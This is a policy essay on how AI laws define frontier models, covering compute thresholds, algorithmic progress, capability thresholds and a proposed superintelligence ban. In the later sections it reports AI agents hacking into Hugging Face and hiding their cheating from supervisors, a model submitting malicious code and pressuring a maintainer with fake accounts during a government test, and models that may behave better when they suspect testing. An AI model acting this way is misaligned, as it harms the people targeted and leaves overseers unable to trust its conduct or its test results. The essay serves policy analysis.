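Lawmakers chose training compute for the first AI thresholds in 2023 because it predicted a model's abilities better than anything else they could measure in advance. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests that training compute now predicts capability less well. Developers have found several ways to make models more capable without much more training compute, and some of these also make compute harder for regulators to check.

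### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and researchers call its average error the loss. Around 2020 they found that loss falls in a regular way as developers increase training compute, along with the size of the model and the amount of text. These patterns, known as scaling laws, have roughly this form:

Loss ≈ constant × (training compute)^(−a)

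The exponent a is small. If it is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent. A developer can therefore train a few small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a model trained with far more compute.

Legislators care about a model's abilities, which improve less smoothly than its loss. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo and colleagues) gives the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Its smaller versions could hardly add or subtract, but arithmetic scores rose sharply once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. A scaling law would have predicted the loss of the larger versions, but not the point at which they learned arithmetic.

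Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, concede that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". More compute lowers the loss, a lower loss usually brings more ability, and more ability allows more harm, but none of these links is exact. They still consider compute the best measure for deciding which models to examine, largely for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud company can confirm it without seeing the model's design or data. A developer could evade a particular test by training a capable model to do badly on it, but using less compute with the same methods would produce a weaker model.

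Heim and Koessler recommend using training compute as a first filter. Developers of models above a compute threshold would notify the regulator and test for dangerous abilities, and the test results would determine most of the safety measures. They compare this to American environmental regulation, where officials check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they start a full risk assessment.

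Over-inclusion is a smaller problem than under-inclusion in a first filter, because later tests can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but nobody has to test a dangerous model below it.

### When a fixed ability gets cheaper

Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In January 2027, a developer needs 4 × 10^26 operations to train a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, and better methods then halve that requirement every year.

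In January 2028, training a model with the same ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations, so the law still applies. In January 2029 it takes exactly 10^26, and the law no longer covers a model as dangerous as the one from 2027. In spring 2032 the compute needed falls below the European threshold of 10^25. Assuming, as before, $2 an hour for an H100 chip and 35 percent utilisation, the training run's cost falls from about $635 million in 2027 to $20 million five years later, even if chips get no cheaper.

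The general rule is:

Time until the ability reaches the line = halving time × log2(compute needed now ÷ threshold)

In the example, the training compute needed for the ability starts at four times the American threshold, so it falls to that threshold after two halvings. It starts at 40 times the European threshold, which takes about 5.3 halvings to reach.

Most published estimates of the halving time are shorter than a year. Researchers estimate it by finding newer models that match an older model's test scores with less compute, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), or by fitting a statistical model to many systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 231 language models, which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That study covered only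 pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, has since revised his view. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), he guesses that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year once later training stages are included, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a higher estimate.

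| Estimate | Compute needed halves every | Example ability reaches 10^26 after | Example ability reaches 10^25 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 12 months | 2 years | 5 years 4 months |
| 2024 study | 8.4 months | 17 months | 3 years 9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | About 3.6 months | 7 months | 19 months |
| MIRI | About 2 months | 4 months | 11 months |

These estimates rest on little data. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. That rate would amount to a 240-million-fold improvement over a year, which Ho treats as a sign that the method can go badly wrong. Developers also train models to do well on popular tests, so test scores may rise faster than useful abilities.

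Researchers also disagree about the cause. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that a few innovations account for most of the measured gains and help more in larger training runs. In its experiments the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds at much larger scales, better methods help small training runs less than large ones, and models trained below a fixed compute threshold will gain dangerous abilities more slowly than the table suggests. Ho thinks better training data also matters a great deal, because models kept improving in the year before he wrote although training compute grew little. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic attributes many recent gains to better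 algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research.

### More training after pre-training

Developers looked beyond pre-training partly because they were running short of good text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, and leading models already used about 15 trillion. Caputo warns that laws built on the growth of pre-training would lose their effect just as new methods increased the risks.

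One of these methods is reinforcement learning. The developer gives a pre-trained model problems with answers that a computer can check, and adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), a paper by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably GPT-4o with additional training. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a set of very difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77 percent. On hard mathematics problems the score rose from 50 to 95 percent. The paper estimates that the additional training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before it answered.

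California's law includes reinforcement learning in a model's total but counts every operation equally. A model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and a tenth as much reinforcement learning totals 9.9 × 10^25, which is below the law's threshold. It may be far more capable than a model that reached 1.1 × 10^26 through pre-training alone, which the law covers. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about the disclosure, Anthropic's totals also include reinforcement learning, so leaving out the later training stages does not explain its low figures.

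The advantage of reinforcement learning may shrink as developers do more of it. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, roughly 10^26 operations, without a significant improvement in performance. If that is typical, total training compute could again become a better guide to capability. But Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute is out of date, because it assumed that later stages usually add about 1 percent.

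### More computation per answer

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. Using more of it can improve the model's answers, for example by letting the model reason at length or attempt a problem many times. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like one trained with 10^27 because it uses 10,000 times as much inference compute. He cites research which found that ten times as much inference can help as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. His example is within that range, since each of its four tenfold increases in inference is worth about 5.6 times as much training.

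The gains from extra inference compute usually level off after it has grown a few hundred or a few thousand times. Getting past that point takes new research, which developers have been doing. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

A compute threshold classifies a model by its training compute, but users decide later how much inference compute to buy. This matters most for misuse, because an attacker may need only a few good answers. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times the computation costs $100. A company could not give such answers to millions of customers for free, but someone planning an attack could easily afford a few. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score on difficult tests fell five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, the $100 answer would cost $10 to $20 a year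 later.

Tools such as web search and programming software can also make a model more capable after training, without adding to its training compute.

### Distillation and training on scattered chips

Distillation transfers ability from a larger "teacher" model to a smaller "student". Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute. If a developer achieved the same ratio with a teacher trained on 3 × 10^26 operations, the student would need 9 × 10^24, which is below both the American and European thresholds. Most rules count only the student's own training. New York's legislature had included distilled models in its 2025 bill, but the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) notes that amendments in March 2026 removed them.

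The harm is limited if the regulator already knows about the teacher model, since the student model's abilities mostly come from it. But a developer may keep the teacher for internal use and sell only the student. California then requires no public report on either model, because the teacher has not been released and the student is below the compute threshold.

Spreading training over many sites makes a model's total compute harder to check, although the total that counts legally stays the same. Dean Ball's 2024 Hyperdimensional essay, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, considered proposals that would have made cloud companies identify customers who bought enough computing for a very large training run. A developer could divide the run among several companies and stay below the limit at each one. The chips would have to keep exchanging updates over long distances,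 which is slow and technically difficult, and Ball did not know whether this would work across companies. He thought it unlikely that developers would ever train leading models on huge numbers of personal computers.

Better methods could make such elaborate schemes unnecessary. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute rules would probably become unworkable if people could train catastrophically dangerous models on small, unmonitored groups of chips. That has not happened, but people can already run capable models at home. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.

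### Drift without clear avoidance

Most capability gains that don't rely on more training compute are drift, because developers would have looked for ways to achieve them even if no law had mentioned compute. Epoch AI explains that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Heim and Koessler also regard better algorithms as natural progress rather than circumvention.

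*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how a developer could deliberately stay below a compute threshold, mainly by shifting work from training that the law counts to methods that it does not. The examples are hypothetical, and no public evidence shows that any developer has deliberately kept a model below a threshold. Anthropic would be an unlikely developer to do this, since McCandlish expects the 10^25 threshold it has asked for to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

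The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because most developers keep their training compute secret. If they published it, an unusual number of models just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would be a warning sign, much like the H20 chip's score just under the export limit.

Developers also have little commercial reason to stay below the current American threshold, because they would be weakening a leading model only to escape California's publication duties and modest penalties. They would have a much stronger reason to stay below a threshold that let officials delay or block a training run.

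### Counting more compute

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators also count unusually heavy inference, and fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. Regulators would allow for up to a tenfold reduction in compute when a developer builds a model from an existing one. The student model above, with 9 × 10^24 operations, could then count as 9 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold but just below the American one.

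Nobody knows the right multipliers. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure these savings. Epoch AI adds that the methods affect one another, since reinforcement learning works better on a model with good pre-training. A developer also can't know before release how much inference its customers will buy. And if a regulator counted the teacher's full training compute towards every student model, a small translation model on a phone could legally count as a frontier model.

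Some researchers use "effective compute", which multiplies a model's training compute by an estimate of how much more efficient its methods are than older ones. Heim and Koessler advise against using it in regulation because the figure depends on which test of ability the regulator picks, and outsiders could not check it without learning a company's trade secrets.

### Lowering or moving the line

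Regulators could simply lower the compute threshold, but they would have to keep lowering it to cover the same level of capability. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to drop to 10^23 within three years, and hundreds of models had already passed 10^23 by May 2025. Regulators could not examine so many models closely, and many of the developers would be small.

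Heim and Koessler point out that the threshold may not need to fall that fast, because a given hacking ability becomes less dangerous over time if defenders use the same AI to find and repair security flaws. But a legislature cannot know in advance how well defenders will do this.

Ord considers adding a second, lower training compute threshold, perhaps at 10^24 FLOP, for models that developers have trained to make good use of heavy inference. This would cover the models most likely to be more capable than their training compute suggests, but he warns that it would make a simple boundary less clear. Regulators and developers could disagree about whether a model had received that kind of training.

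Another option is a threshold that moves automatically with the largest models. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. This would keep the number of covered models manageable. The Center for Data Innovation is concerned about that number and cites a projection of more than 200 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2030.

For a fixed danger, however, the line would move in the wrong direction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Suppose the largest run today uses 10^27 operations, so the line starts at 10^26. In the example, the line would rise fivefold a year while the compute needed for the cyberattack model halved each year, so the model would fall below the line after about seven months instead of two years. Developers would also have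 to know how much compute their largest competitor had used, which is usually secret.

### Rules for companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed instead that the law identify companies, for example by how much they spend on AI research and development, and apply duties to each company's work as a whole. It would then matter much less how a company divided its compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning and distillation.

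This would also cover models that a company never releases. Ord thinks developers may increasingly use heavy inference to produce training material for the next model, so that their best systems improve without outsiders noticing. He sees this as a reason to consider rules for companies.

A test based on research spending would also cover start-ups with no sales yet and companies whose models all stay below 10^26 training operations, both of which California's revenue test misses.

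A spending test would need its own accounting rules. A company that makes both chatbots and self-driving cars would have to say which engineers and chips count as AI research, and could divide the work among affiliates or label it as product support. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, show how detailed the records might have to be. They propose that AI companies log all their computing and its purpose, so that outsiders could verify a slowdown in research. They argue that the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

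The test would also cover companies that spend heavily but whose models pose little danger, and miss small companies that build a dangerous model cheaply. A small company could start from another developer's powerful published model and spend a few million dollars on reinforcement learning. As training gets cheaper, more companies could do this while staying well below any spending threshold meant for the largest laboratories.

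## Definitions by what an AI model can do

Legislators worry about what an AI model can do, which training compute, revenue and research spending measure only indirectly. A law could instead name the abilities that worry them. A capability threshold is a level of demonstrated or possible ability at which a duty applies to an AI model, however much compute its developer used to train it. The EU's "high-impact capabilities" are a version of this, but the EU defines them by comparing models with one another. Most thresholds tied to a particular danger come from AI companies, which wrote them into their own safety policies before legislatures tried to set any.

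### From a described harm to a duty

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists dangerous abilities and the precautions the company will take when a model has them. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known kinds and a higher one for novel kinds. In the policy's 2025 wording, a model reached the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons of known kinds.

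To act on such a description, a company needs a test, a score that would cause concern and a duty that follows from that score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives an example. Nobody can safely test whether a novice could make a biological weapon, so Anthropic tested the planning stage. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring one. Those with only the Internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic decided that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it added filters against weapons questions and tighter security against theft of the model, though it never concluded that the model had reached the threshold.

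By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity have to apply for Mythos.

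The description of the harm is function-based, but the score is a proxy. It is a closer proxy than an operation count, but the writer of a highly graded plan may still be unable to carry it out.

Company thresholds also depend on the company, which can rewrite its own policy but could not rewrite a statute. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, an article for the campaign group ControlAI, describes OpenAI's announcement that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest risk rating in its framework, in one of its models. The article also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that made such assessments.

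### Abilities named in a statute

California's SB 1047 had a capability test for a few months. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but also any model that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, judged by common benchmarks. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the drafters did not want the bill to become obsolete as training grew more efficient. Anthropic's 2026 models would probably have met this test even where they fell below 10^26 operations, because they are far ahead of anything available in 2024. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the legislature replaced the test with the $100 million cost condition, which excluded models trained for less.

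The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, relies much more heavily on abilities. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Associated Press reporter Joey Cappelletti, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), wrote that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

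*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that can "match or exceed" human thinking at many kinds of task, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Associated Press, which saw the bill before its release, described the first test as covering a system that "exceeds" human ability and did not mention matching it.

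That difference could decide whether the ban applies today. The summary also doesn't specify which humans the AI is compared with. A chatbot that drafts contracts, explains blood tests and writes software may already match an average adult across a broad range of tasks. If the comparison is with the best specialists in every field, no current model qualifies. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to meet that standard by 2030 and thinks it could do so in 2027.

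### The precursor traits

The bill also bans systems that are not yet superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes several of the others. The traits include these:

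| Trait | Evidence from present models |
|---|---|
| "The capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development | Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI did 26 percent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| "Uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as reaching its lower biology threshold |
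| Deceiving humans | OpenAI's agents hid their cheating from their supervisors |
| Modifying its own functions | Unclear, since an agent that edits its own instructions might count |

The research figure comes from GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which adds that the share was 1 percent five months earlier. On deception, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

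Reason's main criticism is that the bill would outlaw the leading models now in use. It relies on the sponsors' press release, in which they said today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". People might dispute whether a model "greatly" accelerates research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. The deception trait may be broader still. A language model that can write a convincing lie for a character in a novel has some capacity to deceive, so its legal status would depend on whether "displays" means that the model can deceive or that it has deceived someone without being asked.

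The bill's sponsors want to stop development before a disaster, so a definition that covers today's models is not necessarily over-inclusive. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the target as machines that humans cannot control. Sanders told reporters that if industry leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar said that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety group.

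On this view, a ban triggered only by superintelligence would come too late, so abilities that appear earlier should trigger it. According to the summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by removing them.

That would be easier for some traits than for others. A developer can train a model to refuse hacking requests, but speeding up AI research depends largely on the ability to write and test software, which many customers pay for. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. A general-purpose model capable of helping with such breakthroughs would probably display at least one of the traits. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, asking for "a more measured approach".

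### Limits on recursive self-improvement

Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might attract Republican votes. According to Reason, the September bill uses the term only once and never defines it, so a narrower bill would need its own definition. There are at least three definitions to choose from.

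| Where it appears | What it names | Whether it applied in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A system able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Yes, by the sponsors' description |
| California's November recommendations | A model designing its own successor without human input | No public example |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | AI progress running at twice its earlier pace because AI does the research | Disputed |

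The Governor of California's announcement calls for the power to impose a cap and for transparency about automated AI research. The state's definition is much narrower than the federal bill's because it includes the phrase "without human input." On Anthropic's scale of automation, 26 percent of work was done with high-level supervision, which is one level below full autonomy, and no work was fully autonomous yet.

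Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, argues on Substack that even an AI model with full autonomy on individual tasks would be far from building its successor. People would still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He thinks this human bottleneck is useful because it gives people enough opportunities to check what the AI is doing. He therefore considers the fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successor without people, a more important and more tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence.

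His target fits the worry about control better than the federal bill's first trait does, since it doesn't cover a researcher who uses AI to write code. But a company could easily avoid it by having one employee approve each new design in a few seconds, and could then truthfully say that a human was involved. A workable law would have to specify what that person must do, such as review the design in enough detail to be able to reject it, and regulators would need access to the company's records to check that this happened.

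Anthropic's own definition is based on the pace of progress rather than on who did what. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly be due to automation rather than extra computing power or other inputs. In November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

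That same week METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published the results of three months' work inside Anthropic. It found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The disagreement could come from the measurements, because well-specified tasks are the ones evaluators can score, while the policy refers to overall progress. People can also reasonably disagree about when AI began to contribute much. The dispute matters little under a voluntary policy, but under a statute it could decide whether a company had committed an offence.

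### What tests can miss

A developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes much later. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that some abilities may not be knowable immediately even when development is complete. This makes it awkward to ban developing or possessing a model with a given trait, because a company might learn only from testing its model that it had already broken the law.

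Developers can reduce this problem by testing during training and acting before a model reaches the danger level. Suppose a company thinks a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 and has never seen a gain of more than 10 points between tests. It could stop training at 70 and add safeguards. This works as long as the next gain is similar to the earlier ones, which Mowshowitz doubts. More frequent tests make large jumps less likely, but each test delays training.

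Benchmarks can also become unreliable. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that developers long used to compare models. In February 2026, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful because some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, which inflated scores, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowered them. A statute that named this benchmark in 2024 would have relied on a flawed measure two years later. SB 1047 referred to "commonly used" benchmarks, which would have allowed replacements, but it did not specify who decides which ones count. A statute could instead describe the ability in general terms and let an agency choose the tests and update them by regulation. The agency could also keep the questions secret so that developers could not train models on them, but developers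 would then find it harder to predict their results.

A low score may reflect poor testing. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the original, longer version of the same programming test. The model solved about 1 percent of the problems when it received relevant files and wrote an answer, and about 12 percent when it had an interface that let it search, edit and run code. Someone who misuses a model will look for such improvements, so evaluators have to look for them too. President Biden's 2023 order and the superintelligence bill try to deal with this by covering models that someone could "easily" modify to show the ability. That is sensible, but the meaning of "easily" is uncertain, and a tool invented a year after release may make an old model more capable than any earlier test showed. Regulators can require new tests after release, but they cannot recall a model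 once the developer has published its weights.

Models sometimes recognise tests, and a test would understate a model's abilities if the model held back in response. In July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario with other models. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output more often stated that they were being tested. The improvement may be real, or some models may behave better when they suspect a test. Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic and studying how models behave in ordinary use.

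The most direct tests are expensive and slow. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with AI or with only the Internet. Together, the tasks resembled the work needed to produce a virus. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the Internet group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences were not significant either.

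This result is better evidence about real danger than a written plan, and it is less alarming than the result of Anthropic's planning trial with a model of the same period. Yet only about nine people completed the core set, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. By the usual statistical formula, a trial would need around 630 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the Internet group's success rate. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the results appeared the following February. A regulator could not run such a trial for every release, but it could run one occasionally to check whether cheaper tests predict what people can do in a laboratory.

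The best argument for Heim and Koessler's compute filter is that it would spare a university with a small model the cost of testing. To cover dangerous models below the compute threshold, officials would also need the power to order tests based on other evidence, such as unusually high benchmark scores or reports of misuse.

Outside evaluators address another objection, that companies grade their own work. A company can give evaluators deep access, as Anthropic did for METR's study, but it can also choose what they examine, as OpenAI did when it limited the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. California has begun to build an alternative with two bills that Governor Newsom recently signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

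### Fair notice

American constitutional law requires a criminal statute to give people fair notice, in words they would understand, of what it forbids. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a man who had moved a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma was convicted under a federal law that covered stolen cars and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because most people understood a vehicle to be something that moves on land.

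A capability threshold may be clearly worded and still leave room for dispute about whether a model meets it. The closest precedent is *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), about a Pennsylvania law that exposed doctors to criminal penalties over abortions when the fetus was or might be viable. Viability depended on several uncertain estimates, and the Court expected experts to disagree about individual cases. The Court held the law void for vagueness, partly because a doctor who made an honest mistake could still be convicted. An AI company whose own assessment differs from METR's would be in a similar position.

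The superintelligence bill is less harsh than that, because it requires at least recklessness, which normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A company that tested carefully and got a wrong answer would have a defence. But many careful tests are inconclusive. When Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could not rule out a dangerous ability, the finding led to more safeguards. Under a criminal ban, a prosecutor could use that statement as evidence that the company knew of the risk and kept the model. With up to 20 years in prison at stake, lawyers would advise researchers to test and write down less. Uncertain scope also leads cautious companies to do more than the law requires and others to do too little by mistake.

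Drunk-driving law is a possible precedent. In *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983), the California Supreme Court upheld a ban on driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.10 percent or more, although drivers cannot feel their exact level. It reasoned that anyone who has drunk enough to approach the limit knows he is taking a risk. Developers of the most capable AI models are in much the same position. However, the legislature had set the limit, and a blood test gives roughly the same result whoever runs it. A legislature could similarly specify an AI test and a passing score, but it would have to replace them when the test became outdated.

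A safer approach is to punish conduct that the developer controls. The statute could describe the dangerous ability broadly and let an agency decide, after outside testing, whether a particular model has it. Penalties would apply to a developer that skipped the tests, falsified the results or ignored the agency's order. The emergency shutdown power that California's report recommends would work this way, since a company would receive an order before it could disobey one. The drawback is delay, as the attack on Hugging Face unfolded within hours, too fast for any agency to have tested the models and issued an order.
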